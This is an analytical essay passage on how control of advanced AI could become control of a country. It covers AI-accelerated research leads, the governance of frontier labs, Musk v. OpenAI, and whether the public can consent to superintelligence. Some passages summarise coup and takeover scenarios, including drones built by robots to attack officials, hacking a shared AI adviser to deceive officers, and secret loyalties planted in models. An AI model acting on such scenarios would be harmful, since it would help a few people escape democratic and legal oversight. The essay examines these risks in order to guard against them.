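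The main reason to expect a larger lead is that AI may soon do most AI research. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power used to train leading models has grown about 4.5 times a year, that better methods make each unit of it about three times as effective each year, and that improvements after the main training add another factor of three. The product is roughly fortyfold a year, although MacAskill and Moorhouse claim only "more than 30x". The number of human researchers grows by a few per cent a year, so once AI did as much research as people do, total research would start to grow at close to AI's rate.

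Anthropic reports that Claude makes over 90 per cent of its code contributions, but this is the company's own measurement. Writing code is also only part of research, since somebody has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. METR's finding that AI has nearly doubled the pace of Anthropic's progress is better evidence because it comes from a separate organisation. If the estimate is right, AI has already sped up research considerably without giving Anthropic a clear lead over OpenAI, which may be getting similar help from its own models.

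A shortage of chips might also slow the research, since a million AI researchers would have to share them for their experiments. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that progress will speed up less in fields that need slow or costly experiments, such as particle physics and drug development. Training frontier models is also costly.

### What a four-month lead is worth

One measure of progress is the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Suppose this length doubles every four months, and that one company is four months ahead of its nearest rival. Its advantage is

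2^(lead ÷ doubling time) = 2^(4 ÷ 4) = 2

If the leader's system can do a 32-hour task, the rival's can do a 16-hour one. Now suppose that AI takes over most of the research and the doubling time falls to one month for both companies. The same four-month lead gives

2^(4 ÷ 1) = 16

The rival's system can now do only a two-hour task when the leader's can do a 32-hour one. If an open model were six months behind, roughly the present lag in cybersecurity, the leader's system could do tasks about 2.8 times as long at the slower pace of progress and 64 times as long at the faster one.

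MacAskill and Moorhouse make the same point about whole economies. If two economies grow at the same constant rate, the one that started earlier stays ahead by the same proportion, but if growth keeps accelerating, that proportion rises. In their example, both economies follow the same path, with size e^(t²) at time t, and the leader is one unit of time ahead. The leader's economy is then e^(2t+1) times as large as the follower's, which is about 20 times at t = 1 and about 150 times at t = 2.

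A sixteenfold increase in the length of tasks an AI system can complete does not imply a sixteenfold increase in political power. A system that can do a week's work by itself has no soldiers, votes or legal authority. It would also fail half the time on tasks of that length, which would make it risky to rely on in a coup. The defenders might need only a system that could recognise what the attackers were doing, and they might have many more chips to run it on.

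The rival would also reach the leader's present level in four months at either pace. The danger depends on whether the leader could do something irreversible before then. Breaking into a government's networks might take days, but building factories and an army of robots would probably take longer than four months, even with excellent AI. A short lead is therefore more dangerous where a country's army already has autonomous weapons that someone could hack. Forethought adds that a leader might make its advantage last by buying more chips, sabotaging competitors, or lobbying for restrictions on them.

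### Chips, electricity and the police

AI companies need data centres, electricity and chips that other companies make, and the police can arrest their executives. A government that discovered a plot could cut off the company's electricity. This is a strong reason to doubt that a chief executive could take over the United States soon, but it depends on officials noticing in time, agreeing on what to do, and being able to manage without the company's AI.

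The Forethought scenario that comes closest to an answer involves a company that has already automated its own work and built a huge base of factories and robots. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make drones, which attack senior officials. By then the company could presumably supply many of its own needs. But the scenario requires a very slow government as well as very capable AI, because the company would have raised trillions of dollars and built its factories in full view while the government did nothing effective until the end.

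A head of state would have much less to fear from the police or from having the electricity cut off, since he already has authority over the forces that might stop him. 80,000 Hours points out that more government control over AI companies could make a takeover by a company less likely and one by officials more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse want data centres and the main parts of the chip industry spread across several democracies. Other governments could then withhold something a would-be dictator needed.

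### Rivals, human soldiers and the spread of AI

Competing companies are the most obvious check on one another. Forethought considers the risk much higher with a single developer, but still serious with several. Competing developers could examine each other's models for secret loyalties, and an army that bought from all of them would not depend on any one chief executive. Competition would be less of a check on a president, because buying from several companies would not help if they all built weapons to a specification that put the president's orders above the law.

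Most soldiers will remain human for some time, but Forethought argues that a plotter may need to control only a small part of the army, because a few battalions have been enough for past coups when the other forces did not intervene. Plotters often keep those forces from intervening by making success look inevitable. In one scenario, most officers rely on the same AI adviser, and the plotters hack it to send them all a message at once that the coup has broad support.

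This reply is only partly convincing, because someone still has to keep the human units in their barracks. Officers can telephone colleagues they trust, and some would surely doubt a machine that told them to accept a coup. A partly automated army would reduce the number of people a plotter had to persuade, perhaps by a lot, but not to zero. Forethought itself tentatively suggests that only human soldiers should respond to a domestic uprising and that autonomous weapons should have a remote off-switch under human control.

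Powerful AI might also spread too quickly for anyone to monopolise it. Open weights make this more likely, and 80,000 Hours adds that companies competing for customers will keep offering better models to everyone. It also expects voters, journalists and most powerful people to fight hard to keep their influence, as long as they can tell what is happening. Forethought replies that companies will probably never release their most dangerous military and hacking systems to the public. Even an ordinary delay of a few months before release could leave everyone else far behind if progress became fast enough.

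The objections are stronger against a takeover by a company than against one by a government. A chief executive would need a long lead over competitors, great secrecy, and either control of military AI or separate weapons, while a president would mostly need obedient AI in institutions already under presidential control.

### How experts rank the danger

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to assess 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk they knew well, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the following five years, from negligible to catastrophic.

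"Power centralization" ranked fourth for expected severity, scoring 3.47 out of 5, just behind three risks tied at 3.49. The experts gave it an 18 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 12 to 25 per cent. Their estimate fell to 11 per cent if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective measures. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5 per cent included it, second only to weapons and cyberattacks.

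The 18 per cent is not an estimate of the chance of a coup, because the category also covers the unfair distribution of AI's benefits. An expert could have been thinking of a few companies getting very rich. The definition of catastrophe is also broad, and includes more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, or damage on the scale of a worldwide collapse of democracy.

The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts. Specialists also tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with good records do. The experts disagreed especially widely about power centralization, which has no history of similar events to learn from. The study is good evidence that many specialists take the problem seriously and doubt that ordinary precautions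 would remove it. It provides little evidence about whether the danger comes from Altman, from a president or from ordinary market power.

### Signs that the danger is rising or falling

The clearest warning that control of advanced AI could become control of a country would be an army that used autonomous weapons widely and let one person command most of them. It would be nearly as worrying if all of those weapons depended on one company's AI. A rule that several officials had to approve major orders would suggest a lower risk, especially if the weapons came from independent developers and the rule held during a real crisis.

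Inside the companies, the number of people who can use the best models matters more than the number who work there. A growing gap between the models available to the chief executive and those available to employees, directors and outside evaluators would be a bad sign. It would also be a bad sign if a company replaced most of its researchers while its models kept improving. It would be reassuring if evaluators, without being told where to look, could reliably find secret loyalties that other researchers had put into test models.

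A company's lead in AI is best measured in months as well as in points on an index. If Anthropic or OpenAI went from being level with its rivals to being six months ahead, and then nine, the argument that competition will keep everyone in check would look much weaker. If AI did nearly all the research at several companies for a year or two and they still kept overtaking one another, the fear that one company will pull far ahead would be hard to justify, but the fear of a president with an obedient army would remain.

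## Whether boards, trusts and charity law restrain the people in charge

A company's board can normally dismiss its chief executive by majority vote, so whoever chooses the directors indirectly decides who runs the company. At most listed companies, shareholders choose the directors, with one vote per share, but none of the five leading American developers follows that model.

| Company | Who chooses the directors | Who could dismiss the leader | Has anyone done so? |
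|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity | The company's board, which the Foundation can replace | Yes, in November 2023, for five days |
| Anthropic | A trust chooses four of seven; the co-founders can decide the other three | The board | No |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, with Larry Page and Sergey Brin holding just over half the votes | Alphabet's chief executive | No |
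| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 61 per cent of the votes | Nobody, unless he agrees | No |
| xAI | Elon Musk, through SpaceX | Nobody, unless he agrees | No |

Zuckerberg's control of Meta comes from a special class of shares with ten votes each, nearly all of which belong to him. In 2025 there were about 340 million of these and about 2.2 billion ordinary shares with one vote each. The special shares therefore carried

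(340 million × 10) ÷ (340 million × 10 + 2,200 million) ≈ 61%

of the votes, although they made up only about 13 per cent of the company. Meta's board could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace the directors who had voted against him. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and he has outvoted them each time.

Musk is in a similar position. SpaceX's filings with American regulators before it merged with xAI put his stake at about 42 per cent of the shares and 79 per cent of the votes. xAI began in 2023 as a benefit corporation and gave up that status a year later without announcing it, so the status does little to restrain an owner who no longer wants it. Musk has given up a post under outside pressure before. In 2018 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, sued him over misleading tweets about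 Tesla. To settle, he gave up the chairmanship of Tesla for three years but stayed on as chief executive.

Demis Hassabis is the easiest of the five leaders to remove, because he is an employee. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, could replace him, and Alphabet's board could replace Pichai. DeepMind's founders spent years asking Google for a legal structure that would make them more independent, but the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Several people could therefore stop Hassabis if he tried to misuse DeepMind's AI, but they could not stop Google's founders, Page and Brin, if the two agreed with each other.

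### The dismissal of Altman

OpenAI's board is the only one of the five that has dismissed its company's leader. In November 2023 OpenAI was a charity that controlled a for-profit subsidiary. The charity's board had six members: Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley.

This board had strong legal powers. It could dismiss Altman without consulting investors, who had accepted that the charity's mission came before their profits. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on the board. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted to remove Altman as chief executive and as a director. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples.

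The directors had little besides their legal authority. Employees were about to sell some of their shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and Altman's departure put the sale in doubt. Microsoft, which supplied OpenAI's computers, had only a few minutes' warning of his removal. On 20 November it offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive, signed it, and so did Sutskever, who had changed his mind. Late on 21 November the board agreed to take Altman back, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

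The directors could legally have held out, and Toner reportedly told executives that letting the company collapse could be consistent with its mission. But while the board could remove Altman from OpenAI, it had no power over where he and the engineers went next. If the company had collapsed, he would have carried on at Microsoft with much of the same staff and no charity overseeing him.

As concessions, Altman returned without a seat on the board and accepted an investigation by the law firm WilmerHale. The firm concluded in March 2024 that the old board had been entitled to dismiss him, but that his conduct had not required it. He then rejoined the board.

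Several of the participants later testified under oath in Musk's lawsuit. Sutskever said in a deposition in October 2025 that he had been thinking about Altman's removal for at least a year, and had waited until most of the directors were not obviously Altman's friends. His long memo for the outside directors relied heavily on what Murati told him, and he had not checked all of it with the people concerned. At the trial in 2026, former directors said they had dismissed Altman partly because he resisted their oversight. The testimony makes the decision look better founded than it did at the time, but also badly prepared. The directors may have been reluctant to publish evidence that was partly second-hand, so employees had to decide whether to side with Altman without the board explaining its accusation.

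Sutskever also testified that the directors discussed merging OpenAI with Anthropic that weekend and putting Anthropic's leaders in charge. The merger did not happen. If it had, an attempt to restrain one powerful chief executive would have put two frontier developers under the control of another.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Two months before the crisis at OpenAI, Anthropic announced a different governance structure. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that being a public benefit corporation lets directors weigh the public interest but does not make them directly accountable to anyone outside the company for doing so.

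Anthropic and OpenAI are both incorporated in Delaware, where members of the public cannot sue a benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose. Only shareholders can, and they need at least 2 per cent of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At Anthropic's closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, $2 million would buy about 22,500 shares. Directors would probably win such a case if they had informed themselves, had no conflict of interest and had struck a balance that a sensible person could approve. A board that favoured profit most of the time could meet that standard.

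The Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to supply the missing supervision. It has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic, who can elect and remove four of the company's seven directors through a single special share. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman, who all advised Anthropic on the arrangement, describe the trustees as experts in AI and ethics. According to *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner and Beacon Bot, 2026), the trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms that they can renew indefinitely.

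The trustees cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. They would have to elect directors willing to do so. They also have no authority over strategy or daily management, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), which carries a Wall Street Journal report, calls the trust opaque and says it can stop some company decisions. The company must warn the trustees before certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give them time to act through their directors.

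Anthropic's public offering in November gave its founders more voting power. The company issued one special share to a firm belonging to its seven co-founders. The share carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters and no claim on profits (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). General votes decide the three board seats that the trust does not fill. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported in August that the plan would give Anthropic's leaders extra voting power for the first time. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the arrangement with those at Zuckerberg's and Musk's companies.

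One difference is that no individual controls Anthropic's special share. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each participating founder has one vote on how to use it, so if all seven participate, Amodei needs the votes of three others. If the founders can't reach a majority, the share generally follows the votes of ordinary shareholders, so a serious quarrel among the founders could leave the decision to public investors.

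Those investors otherwise have little say. The founders hold about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options, which is roughly 9 per cent of the company at its $1.5 trillion valuation. Amazon and Google hold 14.6 and 13.4 per cent, but their shares carry no vote on general matters. Both companies also sell computing power to Anthropic, and those contracts may give them more influence than their shares do.

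On paper, the trust's four directors could dismiss Amodei over the opposition of the other three, but only if all four seats were filled and all four directors agreed. In April 2026 the trust completed its majority by appointing Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Jay Kreps resigned from another of the trust's seats in May, and that seat was still empty on 7 October. During those months, any three of the six remaining directors could have blocked Amodei's dismissal. Zinner and Beacon Bot add that one of the trust's four choices needs additional approval.

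The founders may also be able to get round the trust. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they can overrule it together with employees, who have their own class of shares with votes on a few protected matters. Years earlier, AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had made a similar complaint about shareholders, who could apparently change or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. In early October Anthropic still had not published the trust agreement, or a voting agreement that might limit whom the trustees can appoint. If Mowshowitz is right, the trust can stop a chief executive who has lost his colleagues' support, but probably not one who has kept it, as Altman did in 2023.

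Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. Its leader, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. Its directors include Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and former White House official Chris Liddell. People with this experience may be well placed to notice an executive hiding things from them, but they would probably need expert help to tell whether he was ignoring a dangerous fault in a model.

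Anthropic's board is in a stronger financial position than OpenAI's was in 2023. The company expects to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, and has contractual commitments of about $71 billion due in the year to September 2027. If the board dismissed Amodei, it would not have to win over an investor within days to keep the computers running, but it would still have to persuade the researchers to stay.

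The trust should become more powerful as founders leave. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, once most have gone, their special share disappears and the board divides into three groups that serve three-year terms, which makes a sudden takeover of the board harder. These changes help only if the founders leave before Anthropic builds the systems people worry about, and Amodei thinks those could come soon.

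### The OpenAI Foundation and its shares

After Altman's return, OpenAI's leaders wanted a structure that would make it easier to raise money. They completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The Foundation can appoint every director of OpenAI Group and remove any of them at any time.

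These powers come from special rights and not from the size of the Foundation's stake, which was about 26 per cent at first. SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date* puts Microsoft's at roughly 27 per cent at the time. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, including the new money. If all of that went into new shares, and neither the Foundation nor Microsoft bought any, it cut every existing stake by about a seventh:

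26% × (1 − 122 ÷ 852) ≈ 22%

The same calculation leaves Microsoft with about 23 per cent. OpenAI has not yet gone public. It filed confidentially for a public offering in June, then delayed, and Brockman now thinks it will be ready in 2027, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026). An offering could dilute the Foundation's stake further without reducing its control, unless OpenAI changed the special rights at the same time.

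O'Brien (2026) writes in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO* that OpenAI remains "technically under the control of a nonprofit". The word "technically" seems fair for now. When the new structure took effect, every director of the Foundation, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, except Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who leads the Foundation's safety committee. The Foundation's power to replace the company's directors is a weak restraint while the two boards have nearly the same members.

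The Foundation also has a financial reason to avoid conflict. If it still holds about 22 per cent of OpenAI, its stake is worth about $275 billion at the $1.25 trillion valuation that Nairametrics reported in November 2026. That stake is probably most of what the Foundation has to give away. The Foundation will also receive extra shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over fifteen years. The directors are not supposed to profit personally from these holdings, but every delay they impose would reduce the money available for the charity's work.

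### How charity law reaches OpenAI

A private trust is set up to benefit named people, who can sue if the trustees misuse its property. A charitable trust holds property for a public purpose, such as curing a disease, so no particular person is entitled to the money. A charity organised as a corporation, like OpenAI's, has directors instead of trustees, but they too must use its assets for its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to make sure that AI which outperforms people at most work benefits all of humanity.

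If everyone a charity is meant to benefit could sue, OpenAI's directors might face eight billion potential plaintiffs. American states avoid this by relying mainly on the attorney general, the state's chief legal officer, to enforce charities' duties on the public's behalf. Donors usually cannot sue after giving their money. An attorney general can ask a court to block a transaction, recover misused assets or remove a charity's directors. OpenAI's charity is a Delaware corporation with its headquarters in California, so the attorneys general of both states supervise it. Only voters in those states elect them, although OpenAI's work also affects people elsewhere.

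Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, the attorneys general of Delaware and California, had real influence on OpenAI's restructuring. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its charity give up control of the business and become a rich shareholder. In May 2025, after talks with both officials, OpenAI decided that the charity would keep control.

Jennings set out OpenAI's commitments when she announced in October 2025 that she would not object to the final plan:

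- The Foundation keeps the sole power to appoint the company's directors, and can remove them.
- On safety and security, those directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The safety committee belongs to the Foundation. It can require extra precautions and can halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
- The committee's chair cannot join the company's board, but can attend its meetings and see the information its directors get.
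- Within a year, the Foundation must have at least two directors, including that chair, who are not on the company's board.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

Bonta secured similar commitments in a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, along with a promise that the company would stay in California.

The rule on safety is stricter than ordinary benefit-corporation law, which would let directors trade safety against profit. The committee's power to halt a release is also unusual, because its members are not supposed to consider OpenAI's revenue. But a leader who wanted AI for his own use would not need to release it. The committee can review how OpenAI develops and releases its models, but Jennings mentioned halting only releases. A chief executive might argue that the committee could demand precautions during training but not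 stop the training.

Charity law protects a charity's property better than it controls how the charity's directors build AI. The attorneys general can act on a breach only if they find out about it. OpenAI must tell them about changes to its governance, but they would get no such notice if Altman persuaded his directors to ignore a warning. The mission is also vague. Directors who approved a risky model could say that getting it to people quickly benefits humanity, and a judge would be reluctant to overrule them on a technical question.

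### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk tried to use charity law to undo OpenAI's restructuring. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he sued in 2024. He claimed that his discussions with Altman and Brockman had created a charitable trust, and that they had breached it by restructuring OpenAI so that the charity no longer had sole control of the business. He also claimed that the two men had unjustly enriched themselves and that Microsoft had helped with the breach. California's attorney general, who could have brought his own case, declined to join Musk's.

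Musk asked the court to unwind the for-profit structure and order the defendants to pay more than $130 billion to charity. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) gives a higher figure than *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (The Decoder, 2026). He also asked the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, the only serious attempt so far to have a court dismiss the head of a frontier developer.

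OpenAI answered that Musk's donations had come without conditions and that nobody had made a binding agreement to keep it a pure non-profit. Its lawyers said the company had to become more commercial because advanced AI costs so much to develop, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat*. They reminded the jury that Musk himself had once proposed a for-profit company, provided he controlled it.

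The trial in Oakland lasted three weeks. The nine jurors advised the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, who would make the decision. On 18 May 2026, after about two hours, they unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. To meet the deadlines, any harm he suffered had to have occurred after August 2021 for his first claim, August 2022 for the second and November 2021 for the third, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury found that it occurred earlier. Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was so much evidence for the finding that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

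The verdict form covered only the time limit for suing. Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether a charitable trust had existed, whether Altman and Brockman had broken it, or whether they had enriched themselves. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and insisted that the two men had stolen a charity.

OpenAI disagrees that the finding was a technicality. Its lead lawyer, Bill Savitt, said the jurors had quickly seen that Musk's case was a story invented after the fact to sabotage a competitor. The verdict was more than a technicality, because to decide that Musk sued too late, the jury had to weigh evidence about what had happened and when, and about what he knew or should have known of OpenAI's commercial plans. The finding damages his claim that OpenAI deceived him for years. But a person can sue too late over a real wrong, so the verdict does not show that Altman and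 Brockman kept their promises.

Musk said the next day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Civil appeals there often take a year or more. Appeals courts rarely overturn a jury's findings of fact, and Gonzalez Rogers has suggested that this will make Musk's task difficult. If he won, the case would most likely return to her court for further proceedings, and the appeals court would be unlikely to order Altman's removal.

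Musk's lawsuit shows why states don't rely on donors to police charities. He could afford a long case, but he was a competitor who would have gained from OpenAI's break-up, and he waited until the company was very valuable. Attorneys general have more time to sue, generally ten years in California when the case concerns a charity's assets. But Bonta and Jennings accepted the 2025 restructuring, so they are unlikely to challenge it unless OpenAI breaks the commitments it made to them.

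### Which structures could stop a determined leader

Nobody inside Meta or xAI could stop Zuckerberg or Musk. Directors could resign in protest, and other shareholders could sue over misused money, but neither group could remove either man. Only outsiders could stop them, and the SEC has restrained Musk in a small way at Tesla. Alphabet would probably stop Hassabis if he acted alone, because other people there control his job, budget and computers.

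Altman and Amodei are harder cases. Anthropic's trust is better designed to dismiss a leader, because its trustees are separate from management and own no shares in the company, whereas most of the OpenAI Foundation's directors have also been directors of OpenAI's company. OpenAI is better equipped to block a particular model, since Kolter's committee can halt a release without dismissing anyone, and two attorneys general could sue if the company ignored the committee. Anthropic's trust has no comparable legal backing because Anthropic was never a charity.

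Both arrangements look weaker against someone with loyal colleagues and time to prepare. Such a leader could suggest agreeable candidates for the board, delay filling vacancies, or tell the directors as little as possible. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, sits on the board's nominations committee. Stock exchanges normally require every member of such a committee to be an independent director, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls most of its board. There is no sign that she or her brother has misused this arrangement.

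AI could strengthen either boards or the leaders they supervise. Altman won in 2023 because OpenAI could not function without its employees. If AI did most of the work, a board that controlled the passwords to the company's models and data centres could dismiss a leader without fearing a mass resignation. If the leader controlled them, he could ignore both the board and the staff. A board that expects to supervise very capable AI should therefore find out now who could lock others out of these systems.

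The most convincing evidence that these structures work would be for directors to dismiss a chief executive who wanted to stay, and for him to be still out of office months later, with the company running and its safeguards intact. It would also be informative, though a smaller test, if Kolter's committee halted a model that Altman wanted to release, or if Anthropic's trustees replaced a director over the founders' objections. OpenAI and Anthropic both delayed models in 2026, but their chief executives presented the delays as their own decisions, so the delays don't show what would happen if a chief executive refused to delay a model.

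A failure might be much less visible. If Kolter lost his post at OpenAI soon after objecting to a release, or if Anthropic's founders changed the trust's powers soon after a disagreement with the trustees, the company would keep its published structure but lose most of the restraint. Anthropic could make a change to the trust's powers easier to spot by publishing the full trust agreement, including the terms for amending it.

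## What it would mean for a public to consent to superintelligence

Boards and trustees answer for a company's conduct, but most people who would have to live with superintelligence did not choose them. Tristan Harris, a long-standing critic of the technology industry, said on a podcast quoted in Daily Maverick that "six people are determining the future for eight billion people without their consent". He also claimed that top AI executives, whom he did not name, see a 20 per cent chance of human extinction and are willing to take it. In Obsolete, Lovely calls Amodei's gamble "nonconsensual".

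The best-known demand for consent is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published in October 2025. Its signatories want governments to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and until it has "strong public buy-in". They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, according to Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026).

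The prohibition would end only if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe and the public also wanted it, so neither group could lift it alone. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed the statement, describes it as simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures, which leaves out the requirement for public buy-in. People who fear concentration of power have a reason to want that requirement, because a perfectly safe system could still give its owners too much power. But the statement does not define public buy-in or say which public it means.

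### Kinds of consent

A patient who signs a form before an operation gives express consent. Nobody has asked the world's population for similar consent to superintelligence, and a developer who needed everyone's signature would never get it.

John Locke thought that most people consent to their government without saying so. He argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that anyone who enjoys a country's protection, even a traveller on its roads, tacitly agrees to obey its laws. A developer might similarly argue that the nearly 1.2 billion people who use ChatGPT each week have accepted what OpenAI is doing.

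David Hume's reply to Locke in *Of the Original Contract* (1748) also counters this argument. Hume pointed out that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language cannot really leave his country. He compared the peasant to a man carried onto a ship in his sleep, who does not accept the captain's authority just by not jumping into the sea. Giving up ChatGPT is easier than emigrating, but it doesn't protect a person from superintelligence. Using ChatGPT shows at most that people find it useful, and about six in seven people in the world don't use it in a given week.

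Other philosophers ask what people would accept if they were choosing fairly. John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing whether they would be rich or poor. He thought they would guard against the worst outcome, which suggests they would refuse a gamble that might kill everyone. The economist John Harsanyi thought they would choose whatever gave them the best prospects on average, in which case they might accept a small risk of extinction in return for very large benefits.

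In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject every principle that would permit it. He compared people's objections one by one instead of adding them up. Suppose superintelligence had a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 90 per cent chance of curing the diseases of old age. An eighty-year-old in Britain, who has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of dying within a year, might want to take the gamble. A ten-year-old, whose risk of dying within a year is below one in 10,000, could reasonably refuse, because she could wait decades for a safer version and still benefit.

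Ronald Dworkin argued against Rawls that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. Asking what people would accept can expose an unfair proposal, but a developer who says people would agree if they understood is still answering for them.

An elected legislature can also authorise a risk on its citizens' behalf. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), the philosopher Seth Lazar argues that people have less reason to complain about a ruler's honest mistakes if they authorised the ruler democratically and the ruler followed proper procedures. He includes people who could have voted but chose not to. His argument also applies to dangerous research, because it concerns who may expose other people to the consequences of a mistake. Lazar writes about the power that platforms and AI systems already have over their users, though, and a company that trains a model is not yet governing anyone.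 No legislature has voted to let a company build superintelligence. Companies are free to try because nobody has forbidden it, which is a weaker kind of permission than a vote.

### How to build it, and whether to

Much of the recent philosophy of AI is about how people should choose a system's values. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that people disagree too deeply about morality for developers to pick the right values and impose them. He looked instead for fair ways to choose principles that people with different beliefs could endorse. These included Rawls's veil of ignorance and voting methods.

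*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) sets out stages by which decisions about AI could become more democratic. It treats Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's consultation on Claude's values as promising first steps.

These proposals would make AI companies fairer, but they mostly assume that someone will build the system. A person could approve of all of Claude's constitution and still not want Anthropic to make Claude superintelligent. Lazar and Pascal, in *AGI and Democracy*, ask the earlier question of whether democracies should allow anyone to pursue AGI at all, and warn that the public may lose its chance to answer if it waits. An assembly of the kind that Ovadya and colleagues favour could take up that question, but a company is unlikely to organise one that might tell it to close.

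### Information, refusal and withdrawal

The Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 after trying Nazi doctors, says that people in an experiment must know enough about it to decide, be free to refuse, and be able to stop. Superintelligence would be an experiment on everyone, so the same conditions are a reasonable test of whether the public has consented to it.

Information is the easiest of these to improve. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), Lazar argues that people who hold high-stakes governing power must be able to explain their decision systems to a reasonably competent citizen. AI developers cannot yet fully explain how their own models reach an answer, and nobody knows how a superintelligence would behave. A public could still consent, just as volunteers for the first trial of a drug accept unknown dangers. Their consent is valid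 if the researchers admit what they don't know and don't hide their worst results. A public would therefore need evidence from people the developers could not silence, including about models that are not on sale.

A public has a real option to refuse only if its refusal would change what happens. An individual cannot opt out of a technology that might kill everyone, so the refusal would have to be collective. Lovely asked Amodei whether any public would choose to allow recursive self-improvement if it could decide through a citizens' assembly or a "Brexit-scale referendum", but got no answer.

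The ability to withdraw is the hardest to secure. People can consent to things they cannot undo. A kidney donor, for example, can change her mind until the operation begins, and she knows when that is. With superintelligence, it is possible that nobody will know when the last chance to withdraw has passed. If one model's research quickly led to a much stronger model inside a company, the public might not learn of it until it was too late to stop.

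Some losses also seem too large for a public to accept on behalf of its successors. Goodin (2011) argues in *Democratically Binding* that one generation of voters cannot bind the next, because democracy requires each generation to be free to make its own laws. He compares this to John Stuart Mill's argument against selling oneself into slavery, which is that respect for people's choices is no reason to respect a choice to give up all later ones. But Goodin allows a country to hand powers to a larger body such as the European Union, provided that body answers to its people.

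On this view, a majority could validly consent to a superintelligence that later voters could switch off, but not to one that nobody could ever overrule, even if the majority expected it to be kind. The objection does not apply to every technology that can't be undone. A legislature can still regulate how people use a chatbot, even though nobody can uninvent it or recall its published weights.

Lazar adds that people need some means of resisting their rulers when the formal limits fail. He imagines a city called Pre-Emptopolis, where software makes it impossible to break the law, so residents never choose whether to obey it. A superintelligence that enforced rules this well could follow a constitution everyone had approved and still leave their grandchildren with no way to change it.

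### Everyone affected, in every country

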